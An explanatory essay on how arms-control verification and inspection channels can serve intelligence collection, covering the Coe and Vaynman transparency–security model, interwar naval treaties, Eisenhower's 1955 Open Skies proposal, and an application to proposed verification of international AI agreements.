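# Transparency and Inspection Channels as Opportunities for Intelligence Collection

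## How verification and spying overlap

Governments that agree to limit their weapons, or promise not to prepare an attack on one another, usually want a way to check that the promise holds. This checking is called verification, which UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute and the London research centre VERTIC, defines as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply with an agreement. To supply that information, states open bases, factories, laboratories and records to foreigners, send one another lists of their equipment, and let foreign aircraft fly over their land. These channels can also let the other side learn things unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman (2021) observes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the people who do this checking dislike hearing it called intelligence collection,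 though both they and the scholars who study them admit at least some connection.

According to UNIDIR, states use verification to deter cheating and to detect it early enough to respond. Detection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating, because a government considering it can't be sure that its rivals will miss it. Verification also gives a government that complies a regular, official way to show that it is complying. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) reports that the United States has treated an agreement as effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat.

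Some exchanges of information are not meant to verify a limit. Under a confidence-building measure, for example, a state might tell its neighbours the date and size of a coming military exercise so that nobody mistakes it for the start of an invasion. Whether or not a limit is involved, access is usually reciprocal. Each government wants to see as much as possible of the others' affairs, but must accept equally deep access to its own. The same state is therefore sometimes the host, which gives access, and sometimes the inspector, which receives it.

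### Monitoring with and without consent

In unilateral monitoring, a state watches another without asking, using its own satellites, sensors, intercepts and spies. Arms control treaties call the technical part of this "national technical means". Intelligence services use the same instruments anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for the US Congress, cites a Soviet general who told a military newspaper in 1989 that satellites could pick out every player on a football pitch, or tell whether an American B-1 bomber carried missiles.

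Cooperative monitoring, which includes inspections, agreed overflights and declarations, needs the consent of the observed state. It can work together with monitoring by a state's own means, such as satellites. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each superpower had to uncover its missile silos on request so that the other could look inside by satellite. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States and Russia still collected most of the information they needed by their own means, and that treaties since the 1980s have added data exchanges, notifications and inspections.

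Negotiators added on-site inspections because satellites miss things. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. When the Soviet Union declared its shorter-range missiles under the treaty, it listed 82 operational launchers. US agencies had estimated between 10 and 30, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* (1988).

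How much an agreement adds to the risk of espionage depends heavily on whether its monitoring requires the host's consent. Vaynman points out that an agreement relying on satellites alone creates no new danger for the state being photographed, because satellites photograph its bases whether or not a treaty exists. Inspectors are there only because the host let them in, so the agreement exposes anything they learn that satellites could not detect.

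### Compliance information and collateral information

Suppose a treaty allows a country twenty missiles at a certain base, and an inspector from the other side comes to count them. The number of missiles is compliance information, meaning what the inspector needs to know to judge whether the host is keeping to the treaty. The inspector also sees the guard posts, the roads and any other weapons in view. This is collateral information, meaning anything else that the same access reveals. UNIDIR considers some of it inevitable. It makes the same point about chemical plants, where inspectors looking for weapons will normally find peaceful production and may gain commercial knowledge.

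Inspectors can learn a lot from what they see around a site. The Los Angeles Times reported that American inspectors at Soviet sites under the INF Treaty would look for the types of radar, radio antennae on parked bombers, and power lines too heavy for a base's ordinary needs. They would also count the uniformed troops of the KGB, the Soviet security service, which had custody of the nuclear warheads.

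The two kinds of information are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A fenced plant with a wide open floor and its own rail line could be making banned missiles. Inspectors who noticed one from the road would pass its location to satellite analysts, who could then monitor it and check old photographs. The inspectors would not know at the time whether they had done their job by finding banned missile production or had given their government a lead on an unrelated military programme that was secret but legal.

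### Three kinds of collection

Critics of inspection tend to call all of this espionage. The word blurs three things that call for different responses from the host.

When the fact that proves compliance is itself useful to an enemy, no inspection procedure can keep verification from giving away intelligence. Vaynman's example is a treaty that keeps some weapon away from military bases. To check compliance, the other side has to know where the bases are, and a list of bases is also a targeting list, which an adversary can use to plan attacks. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the general problem the transparency–security trade-off: openness that proves compliance also helps an adversary in a conflict or an arms race. How much the host gives up by revealing such a fact depends on what the rival already knows. Commercial satellite firms now sell images sharp enough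 to show a base in some detail, so the location of a large one may no longer be much of a secret.

Opportunistic collection happens when a legitimate inspector notices more than the rule requires. A host can decide where inspectors go, when they arrive and how long they stay, but it cannot stop them from looking around. Even if it confiscates their notes, it does not know what they remember. Vaynman thinks it is rational for any state to collect what it can in this way, and she writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted. This is consistent with the newspaper's report at the time that the Pentagon was setting up an inspection agency of about 400 people, whose experts included officers and civilians trained in engineering and intelligence.

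Covert collection happens when an intelligence service uses the channel as cover. The inspector may be a spy who wants to recruit sources, help to organise a coup or gather targets for a strike, to take the possibilities that Coe and Vaynman list. Equipment can be covert too. A Soviet defector claimed that Soviet officials on a visit to American aircraft plants had worn shoes with adhesive on the soles, so as to carry away metal filings and learn which alloys the builders used. (That was a factory visit and not a treaty inspection, and the story rests on the defector's word.)

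In practice, the line between opportunistic and covert collection depends on what the two sides have agreed to tolerate. From the end of the Second World War, the American and Soviet armies in Germany each accepted a team of 14 intelligence officers and men from the other side, who were allowed to travel within limits and learn what they could. People called it "legalized spying". Even so, in 1985 a Soviet sentry shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, a member of the American team.

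People outside governments cannot say with much precision how much intelligence inspectors have collected. Both superpowers avoided the subject in 1988, partly because neither wanted to give domestic opponents of arms control an argument. Krass (1985), in a book on verification for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued that verification is so bound up with sensitive military intelligence that it requires secrecy, and that most people will therefore never be able to judge for themselves how well the monitoring works.

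### What a host can do about each

A host cannot filter out the information that verification unavoidably reveals. It can refuse the agreement, accept the loss, or protect the sites so that the information is less useful.

Opportunistic collection is easier to limit. Many treaties provide for managed access, which lets the host conceal unrelated secrets or route inspectors around them while still answering the compliance question. UNIDIR mentions shrouds over equipment, computers that the host turns off for the visit, and access to a random selection of areas instead of the whole site. Negotiators can also agree to use an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object, such as a nuclear warhead, and shows the inspector only an agreed result, perhaps just yes or no. All such methods aim at what Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls filterability, meaning that the host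 can separate compliance information from collateral information and check that the inspector received only the former.

Covert collection violates the terms on which the host admitted inspectors. Inspectors from international bodies are usually legally obliged not to reveal sensitive information, and some treaties let a host reject proposed inspectors individually or by nationality. Such vetting will miss some spies. The damage can also outlast the operation, because a host that suspects espionage may block inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq, which expected the United States to use the inspections in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

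Defences against spying also look like cheating. When an international team visited the Soviet chemical depot at Shikhany in the 1980s, it found freshly painted walls, resurfaced roads and brushed-over ground. A US official attributed this to a wish to keep the visitors from taking samples. Samples might have revealed a violation or legitimate secrets, and the paint would have hidden either. UNIDIR distinguishes managed access, which the treaty allows, from concealment measures, which illegally hide relevant evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment advised the United States to treat frequent and unjustifiable obstruction as a possible sign that the other side meant to leave the treaty.

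Protecting secrets during inspections also costs far more than carrying out the inspections. The Office ranked the loss of sensitive information as the first major potential drawback of inspections and expense as the second. It added that most of the money would go toward reducing the intelligence losses. Sending and receiving inspectors under the INF Treaty cost the responsible US agency about $40 million a year. Preparing American sites for Soviet inspectors under START might have cost a few hundred million dollars for some tens of sites, and tens of billions for many hundreds.

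### What a channel can expose

Across the various channels, the losses fall under four headings: places, people, methods and weaknesses.

Locations are the simplest information to collect, since a declaration gives addresses and an inspection confirms them. Inspectors can also learn about people. At Soviet missile sites, they were to look for the identity of programme leaders and the quality of the engineers, which an intelligence service needs to know before it tries to recruit someone. American officials worried most about revealing methods, such as production processes, materials and plant design, because Soviet inspectors might come across parts of the stealth programme or the radar that guides weapons to their targets. Weaknesses are often what a military least wants to show. An inspector who learns how ready and reliable a missile force is also learns how likely it is to fail. Between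 the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were.

The inspecting state can also lose secrets. To accuse another state of a violation, it may have to produce evidence that reveals how good its satellites or intercepts are. The Office of Technology Assessment counted this among the drawbacks of verification.

Inspections that give both sides equal access can still benefit one side more than the other. William Harris of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expected the United States to benefit more from the same amount of information, because the Soviet Union already knew so much about America's open society. Others thought the Soviets would gain slightly more if they obtained American technology. These forecasts predate the inspections, and they mainly show that each side's gain depended on what it lacked.

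### The same channels for AI

Researchers have proposed fairly detailed ways for states to check one another's promises about artificial intelligence, and these closely resemble older transparency and inspection channels.

Most of the proposals start from compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute is appealing because the amount used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and because the hardware sits in large data centres that are hard to hide.

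Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a laboratory's most important secret because anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the training.

Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers try prompts, tools and further tuning to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. From a thorough test, they can therefore learn both whether a model can do something dangerous and how to get it to do so.

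Some of these channels already operate inside states. The Board noted in 2025 that the EU, the United States and China had all adopted laws or initiatives under which developers report on their systems and oversight bodies conduct audits. The more intrusive channels between rival states are still largely proposals. The Board describes one in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and compute providers would confirm the notice before granting access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise pairs self-reporting with outside checks, and assumes that governments have the political will to cooperate.

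The three kinds of collection also apply to AI agreements. A list of data centres could serve as a targeting list, and this exposure is unavoidable if the list is what proves compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this risk as tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. It describes declarations of what the compute is used for as a much greater risk, because these would contain weights and algorithms. According to Daley, a monitor checking only whether a training run had stayed under a limit could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. He adds that the inspecting state can store innocuous-looking data and reanalyse it years later with better AI, a problem that hardly arises when counting missiles. He thinks some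 leakage is unavoidable, and calls it conjecture whether a monitoring system for AI compute could achieve filterability against a hostile state.

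## A model of the conflict between assurance and exposure

Some leakage need not rule out an agreement. Coe and Vaynman built a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of two rivals who each choose their best move given what the other will do, to work out how much leakage an agreement can bear. Building weapons is expensive, and two rivals would usually be better off if both held back, yet governments rarely agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect. They ask why states so often refuse to allow this.

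### The moves

State A monitors, and state B may arm. (An extension in the appendix lets both states do both, with similar results.) They dispute something, such as territory, that is worth 1 per period to a state that holds all of it. In each period, A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and whether to accept the offer. If B refuses, conflict follows. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend k on trying to arm, which succeeds with probability λ.

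"Conflict" here includes limited strikes, sanctions, an arms race and support for a coup as well as war, since all are costly and protect A's power relative to B's.

If B succeeds in arming, A learns of it at once. A detects a failed attempt only with probability τ_c if B is closed and τ_o if B is open, where τ_o is at least as large as τ_c.

Each side also has an expected value from conflict, W. For B this is W_n^B if it has newly armed, W_c^B if it is unarmed and closed, and W_o^B if it is unarmed and open. A's values have the same subscripts. The important assumption is that B's opening up not only improves A's chance of catching it cheating but can also raise A's value from conflict (W_o^A ≥ W_c^A) and lower B's own (W_o^B ≤ W_c^B).

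In Proposition 1, where there is no agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. A already expects B to arm, so B hides nothing by staying closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in the appendix that B stays closed because A would use any openness to offer B less or to fight on better terms. A state's refusal of inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it has a forbidden programme.

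### Agreements that need no access

In a deal, B refrains from arming and A offers B a larger share than it otherwise would. If A catches B arming, both return to how they would act without a deal, which is worth V_c^A to A and V_c^B to B. Each side discounts the future by a factor δ per period, so the whole dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ). By keeping the deal, the two sides together save the surplus S = 1/(1 − δ) − V_c^A − V_c^B.

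Proposition 2 gives the condition for a deal in which B stays closed:

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_c^B)

The right side is what B expects to gain from one secret attempt to arm, minus the cost of the attempt. The left side is what B expects to lose, which is S, the most A can offer for compliance, times the chance that A finds out, either because the attempt succeeds (λ) or because it fails and A notices (τ_c(1 − λ)).

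It follows that a deal without access exists if and only if A's own means of detection are good enough relative to B's temptation to cheat (Corollary 1). Coe and Vaynman call the minimum ability to detect cheating that A needs the transparency requirement. It is higher when B could arm quickly or when arming would shift power a great deal. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban because a few hidden weapons would shift power more under the ban. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because they are large and don't look like civilian goods.

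In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers on both sides, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials had privately concluded that inspections of their own factories were not in their interest either. By the time of SALT I, the 1972 agreement on long-range missiles, satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspectors. They limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see the launchers. Better satellites were only part of the change, since the Soviet Union had also opposed the 1964 freeze because it was behind in numbers.

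### Agreements that need access

If A can't see enough from outside, B has to open up, and under Proposition 3 the deal then has to meet two conditions. One is the transparency requirement again, with τ_o in place of τ_c:

δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

Here V_p^B is B's payoff when A punishes it. A may have learned enough to prefer attacking an open B to returning to no deal. The punishment is then worth W_o^A to A and W_o^B to B, and these values also go into S.

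The other condition deals with open betrayal, and Coe and Vaynman call it the security requirement:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A can always use what it has learned and attack, which is worth W_o^A, and B can shut the inspectors out and try to arm, which is worth the terms that follow. The 1 is the current period's prize, which A and B have already divided. A deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking the deal, so the two amounts together can't exceed the total value available.

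Under Corollary 2, if openness has no effect on how a conflict would go, a deal always exists and the monitoring never has to be perfect. This holds even if B could arm very fast and A would respond slowly, because B would arm just as fast and A would respond just as slowly without a deal. If A is nearly certain to see cheating when it happens, the deal leaves A no worse off militarily and saves both sides money.

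Corollary 3 covers the case in which openness exposes B. Let τ_min be the lowest detection probability that keeps B honest, and τ_max the highest at which A would still keep the deal instead of exploiting what it has learned. An open deal exists if and only if τ_min ≤ τ_max, and any level of access between the two supports one. When exposure rises steeply with access, τ_max falls below τ_min and no level of access satisfies both governments.

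### An example with numbers

These figures are invented for illustration and don't come from Coe and Vaynman. Let δ = 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by k = 0.1 and succeeds with probability λ = 0.2, and a newly armed B would get W_n^B = 6.5 from conflict. Without a deal the two sides end up in conflict, worth 6 to A and 3 to B, so a deal saves 1. A detects nothing from outside (τ_c = 0). If B opens enough for A to detect cheating with probability τ, the value of conflict rises by sτ for A and falls by sτ for B. The number s measures how severe the trade-off is.

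A deal without access fails, because B would expect to gain 0.53 by cheating and to lose only 0.18. If B opens, the two requirements become:

0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.53 + 0.18sτ (transparency)

9.63 + 0.9sτ ≤ 10 (security)

| Severity s | τ needed to keep B honest | τ that security allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 0.49 | any | A deal at any τ from 0.49 up |
| 0.5 | at least 0.56 | at most 0.82 | A deal between 0.56 and 0.82 |
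| 1 | at least 0.65 | at most 0.41 | No deal |

The range closes at an s of about 0.70. For example, with s = 0.5 and τ = 0.7, attacking an open B would be worth 6.35 to A, and shutting the inspectors out and arming would be worth about 3.59 to B. These add up to slightly less than 10, so a split of 6.4 and 3.6 satisfies both, and both do better than in a conflict. With s = 1 and τ = 0.65, attacking would be worth 6.65 to A. That leaves at most 3.35 for B, which would do better to shut the inspectors out.

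Exposure also does damage by raising the detection needed to keep B honest, from 0.49 at s = 0 to 0.65 at s = 1. A wants a larger share in return for not attacking, which leaves less to reward B for complying.

### What makes exposure costly

The access inspectors need depends partly on the weapon. If it is small, quick to build, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods, they have to visit more places and look more closely to reach the same confidence. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. A few large plants make fissile material, slowly and in ways that are hard to disguise. Building the weapon is a small job that a state could do at any of many military bases and pass off as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to all of them.

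The risk of inspections also depends on what else the host keeps nearby. They expose less in a country where private firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on military affairs. They expose more where the army runs the factories and the government hides the state of the economy or dissent among its officers. Coe and Vaynman use this argument to defend the nuclear agreement that Iran reached in 2015 with the United States and other powers. The agreement provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Easy access to those bases would have addressed what critics saw as a gap in the monitoring, but it might also have helped the United States identify targets, and Iran might have refused a deal that included it.

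### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties, signed between the two world wars, limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of the great powers' large warships but included no inspections. The powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any.

A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could follow its progress. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the numbers of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty was confident that a large one would soon be discovered.

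Armies and air forces were much harder to count. British officials noted that conscription gave France a supply of skilled mechanics it could draft into its air force in an emergency. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have resolved these uncertainties, as they had for a time in Germany, where the Allies supervised disarmament on site under the Treaty of Versailles. Both British and French officials thought the supervision worked, and France insisted on similar inspections in any wider agreement.

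Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried, among other things, that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

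This is good evidence for the theory. The same governments, meeting at the same conferences, agreed on one kind of weapon but not on others, and the reasons recorded in their private papers match the two requirements. The British fear doesn't quite fit the model, because Britain worried mainly about France, which was not going to attack it. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Treaty of Locarno, and British ministers thought the French would stop believing in the guarantee if they saw how little Britain had to back it up. American fears about the Philippines fit the model better. Much of the documentary record Coe and Vaynman cite is British, so there is less evidence of how the other governments weighed the risk.

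Coe and Vaynman find little support for a rival explanation, that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Each government described the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and the conferences never agreed on a definition. The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them after political changes at home, although monitoring was no harder than before.

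The arms races in the paper's three cases (the interwar years, the Cold War and Iraq) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The cases were also chosen for their variety, and three cases can't show how often the trade-off prevents an agreement.

### How the tools of monitoring change the trade-off

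Coe and Vaynman looked at weapons and states but said little about monitoring itself. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman adds three factors that depend on the monitoring tools.

In the model, better unilateral monitoring raises τ_c and makes more deals possible without access. Sensors can improve by picking out smaller objects, looking more often or costing less. But a host that knows how the sensors work can hide from them. In 1979, American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US satellites, and members of Congress asked whether satellites could still verify the SALT II agreement on long-range weapons.

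Demonstrable control matters once the monitor has to come inside. Control is demonstrable when the two sides can set what a tool collects and the host can confirm the setting. A host can choose where a fixed camera points and how sharp its picture is, but it cannot control a visiting inspector in this way. Control is hard to demonstrate with new or secret tools because the monitoring state would have to reveal how they work, so old, familiar equipment has an advantage even when it performs worse. In the model, good control lowers s.

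The last factor is the host's ability to conceal things, which has two opposing effects. If the host can hide violations more easily, the monitor needs more access to be equally sure, which raises τ_min. If the host can hide unrelated secrets more easily, access harms it less. Most new methods of concealment probably do both, and Vaynman doesn't think anyone can say in general which effect will be larger.

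Vaynman then applies the factors to particular technologies. She expects small satellites to make agreements more likely. She expects drones to help when states use them from outside, but a host would have trouble confirming that a visiting drone had kept to its route. She expects artificial intelligence used for monitoring to make agreements less likely overall. It speeds up the analysis of satellite images, but a host can't easily learn what the other side's software will extract from an inspection. In 2021 she also doubted that AI could read images reliably. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but her point about control doesn't depend on that doubt.

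### Who decides how much monitoring is enough

In the model, both governments know the value of every parameter except whether B is arming. Real governments argue about the other parameters, often internally. In *The politics of verification* (1999), Nancy Gallagher studied American negotiations over a nuclear test ban from Eisenhower to Clinton. She found that the dominant assumptions about verification in US policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on serious limits. She describes a slow process of building coalitions across divisions between and within states. On this view, how much verification counts as adequate depends heavily on what it takes to hold a coalition together. She expected compromises over verification to keep shaping major agreements after the Cold War, since its end had not settled how much checking was appropriate.

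Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes so much trouble only because the trade-off between assurance and exposure is usually severe. If inspections had exposed nothing, the two superpowers could have settled the argument between hawks and doves by adopting enough monitoring to satisfy the most suspicious faction on either side.

Coe and Vaynman's reply is partly right, but Gallagher's argument holds up better than they suggest. In the example above, with s = 0.5, suppose a hawk in A's government thinks that a newly armed B would get 7 from conflict instead of 6.5. By the hawk's estimate, B will cheat unless τ is at least 0.70, but security allows at most 0.62, so the hawk sees no acceptable deal. A colleague who believes the figure is 6.5 sees a wide range of acceptable deals. If s were 0, both would accept any τ above about 0.61, as Coe and Vaynman claim. But when the trade-off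 is moderate, the outcome can depend on whose estimate prevails inside the government. Coe and Vaynman nearly concede this in their appendix, where they describe the domestic divisions as differing estimates of how likely and how serious Soviet cheating would be.

Officials within the same government also disagree about how much exposure to accept in return for assurance. In 1984, when the American government was preparing its position on a treaty to ban chemical weapons, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted unimpeded inspection of all military and government-owned sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the Soviet Union could then enter sensitive facilities unrelated to chemical weapons just by lodging a complaint.

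Vaynman, who co-wrote the model, has since given domestic politics a larger role, mainly politics in the rival state. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that states are more likely to sign one when upheaval in the other country makes them unsure of its intentions. States that had expected cooperation and managed without a formal agreement now want a lightly monitored one as a hedge, while states that had expected cheating now think an agreement is worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring. This helps explain something the earlier model leaves open, which is why an impossible deal can become possible within a year even though the secrets at a military base may have changed little.

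### Whether inspectors can prove a negative

Corollary 2 depends on the claim that enough access would always reveal cheating. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that it would not have in Iraq, because inspectors could not prove that Iraq had stopped pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that, in principle, inspectors could have watched every suspicious facility continuously for far less than the war cost. They add that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, settled the question at modest cost.

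The Survey Group is a weak comparison because it worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, with access that no host would grant by consent. This may not matter for Coe and Vaynman's argument, which only requires that enough transparency was possible and that Iraq had security reasons to refuse it. The objection is stronger when the banned item is very small or easy to copy. For a cyber weapon, even inspectors who could go anywhere might not become nearly certain of compliance, so a deal could fail without any exposure.

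The model also leaves out the cost of monitoring, on the assumption that it is usually negligible next to the cost of arming. That assumption is reasonable for the cost of sending inspectors, but less so for the much larger cost of protecting secrets from them.

### The promise not to exploit access

The security requirement exists because A can't bind itself to ignore what it learns. If A could credibly promise never to use the inspections for military advantage, B could open as far as necessary, and Corollary 2 would apply. Debs and Monteiro showed that arming, or a war to prevent it, can happen only if one side can't see whether the other is arming. Coe and Vaynman argue further that this uncertainty persists only because the monitor can't make such a promise.

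A could delegate the inspections to a third party that reports only whether B is complying. This removes the trade-off only if B believes that A has not placed its own spies among the inspectors, and A believes that the inspectors would report a violation if they found one.

For most rivals the assumption seems realistic, because no court can punish a state for acting on what its inspectors saw. The model is less realistic about what happens when access ends. In the model, B can remove A's whole military advantage by closing again, as if A forgot everything it had learned. Actual inspectors go home knowing where the bases are and who works there. Including this lasting knowledge in the model would not necessarily make agreements rarer. B would be warier of opening, but once it had opened, it would gain less by closing again.

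## Open Skies and the Soviet case against inspection

On 21 July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva to discuss disarmament. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments. Each would also let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. The plan soon became known as Open Skies.

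Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal aimed to guard against a surprise nuclear attack. His speech, which is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference to the Department of State* (1955), set no limit on any weapon. Eisenhower said that nobody had found a way to make certain that a country had given up its nuclear weapons. He wanted to test methods of inspection first, and then to reduce arms only as far as inspection could confirm the reductions. The flights therefore had no arms limits to check. They could only reassure each side that the other was not preparing to attack, and photographs good enough for that would also show a great deal unrelated to an attack.

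### What each side would have learned

On the day before the speech, the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told his deputy in Washington that military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets". He added, in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955), that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic. Much of what a Soviet camera could find in the United States was already public, while the Soviet Union kept even the location of many factories and bases secret.

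The Central Intelligence Agency had considered the same problem in a 1951 estimate of what would happen if the two countries agreed to count and inspect each other's armed forces. Coe and Vaynman quote it at length. The CIA wanted to force the Soviet Union to disclose as much as possible while keeping the risk to the United States small, but called these aims "largely contradictory". Frequent and unrestricted inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things, but would also expose more American secrets.

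The CIA expected the United States to gain relatively more "collateral" information than the Soviet Union, because Soviet society was closed. This included the state of the economy, weapon quality, training standards and how well units maintained their equipment. In atomic research, it expected the Soviets to gain more. They had learned little about American work by their own means, so detailed inspection would let them "gain heavily". The agency recommended keeping technical specifications out of any inspection, and accepted that the United States would collect less intelligence as a result. When it reconsidered the question in 1954, it saw a "grave danger" that the Soviet Union would successfully exploit any inspection system.

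Open Skies came close to what the CIA would have wanted. Aerial photographs show where things are, which was what the United States knew least about, but they show little of how a warhead works. A week after the speech, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, said the exchange would not include nuclear weapon designs. Whether or not the planners reasoned this way, the plan would have exposed secret locations, of which the Soviet Union had more, and protected weapon designs, the secrets that mattered most to the United States.

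Some Americans still thought Open Skies too dangerous. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes crossing the country on "peaceful" reconnaissance and dropping nuclear bombs all at once. Dulles replied that the flights might need relatively few aircraft.

### The Soviet reasons

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired that afternoon's session and promised to study the proposal. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected it at the buffet afterwards. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote the US record of the conversation, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said that the flights would do nothing for disarmament or security, and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He argued that the right way to reduce tension was to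 reduce armaments, which the American plan would not do.

Eisenhower then turned to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who had commanded Soviet armies against Germany, and said that Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. He may have been right about reassurance, but his example supported Khrushchev's argument, because photographs taken in peacetime remain useful if war breaks out.

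*Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990), a history of the proposal, describes the further reasons Bulganin gave over the next two months. On 5 August he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that aerial photography would not work because both countries were so large that either could hide anything it liked. Both this objection and Khrushchev's complaint about spying can hold, because a government can move or camouflage bombers and missiles but cannot hide a steelworks or a railway junction. Flights could therefore fail to warn of an attack and still give the other side a list of targets.

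In a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September, Bulganin said he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, if all states submitted it to an international body. He complained that the plan left out forces and bases in other countries. This was reasonable, since the United States had bases around the Soviet Union that the flights would not have covered. On 7 October the United States offered to extend the inspections to other countries, including its own bases there, but the Soviet government did not accept that either, so the overseas bases were probably not the main obstacle.

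In May the Soviet Union had proposed its own plan, which would put ground control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where foreign observers would watch for armies massing to attack. Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of forces. Eisenhower thought the posts would need too many inspectors, and he concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare.

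The posts would also have revealed less than aerial photography. An observer at a railway junction sees what passes through it, which the host knows in advance. A plane photographs everything along its route, and the host learns what the pictures revealed only if the other side tells it. The Soviet plan would have given some warning of an attack while keeping the interior of the country closed.

In a *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1955), sent in October, Eisenhower said the United States could accept the Soviet ground teams along with his own proposal. Bulganin declined aerial inspection again on 1 February 1956. A month later Eisenhower partly met the complaint that his plan involved no disarmament by offering to work out arrangements, with safeguards, under which no country would add newly produced uranium or plutonium to its stock of weapons. By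 then each side had conceded something to the other's argument, but the Soviet government still would not open its whole territory before disarmament was well advanced. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had said the previous autumn that aerial photography could come in the final stage.

### Whether Eisenhower expected a refusal

Khrushchev said, and may have believed, that the plan was mainly propaganda. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records the account of their exchanges that Eisenhower gave his advisers a week later. The day after the speech, Khrushchev remarked in front of others that there were always people at conferences who made proposals they knew others would reject. Eisenhower looked at him and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev replied that he had not meant the President.

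The American planning papers give some support to his suspicion. In his telegram of 20 July, Dulles hoped that a "spectacular" offer would take away the advantage the Soviets had gained from their "ban the bomb" slogan. He wanted the offer to look spontaneous and told his deputy that nobody in Washington should let slip that the government had planned it. The Americans did not tell the British and French in advance.

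According to Boulden, the idea came from a panel of experts whom Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's assistants, gathered at the Quantico marine base in June. The panel believed that the American military lead would shrink over the next five years. It wanted an offer that would test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If the Soviet Union was not, the United States could begin a large arms programme to keep its lead. Dulles had worried that such an offer might be made for momentary effect, but he changed his mind because he thought it combined drama and substance at no risk to the United States.

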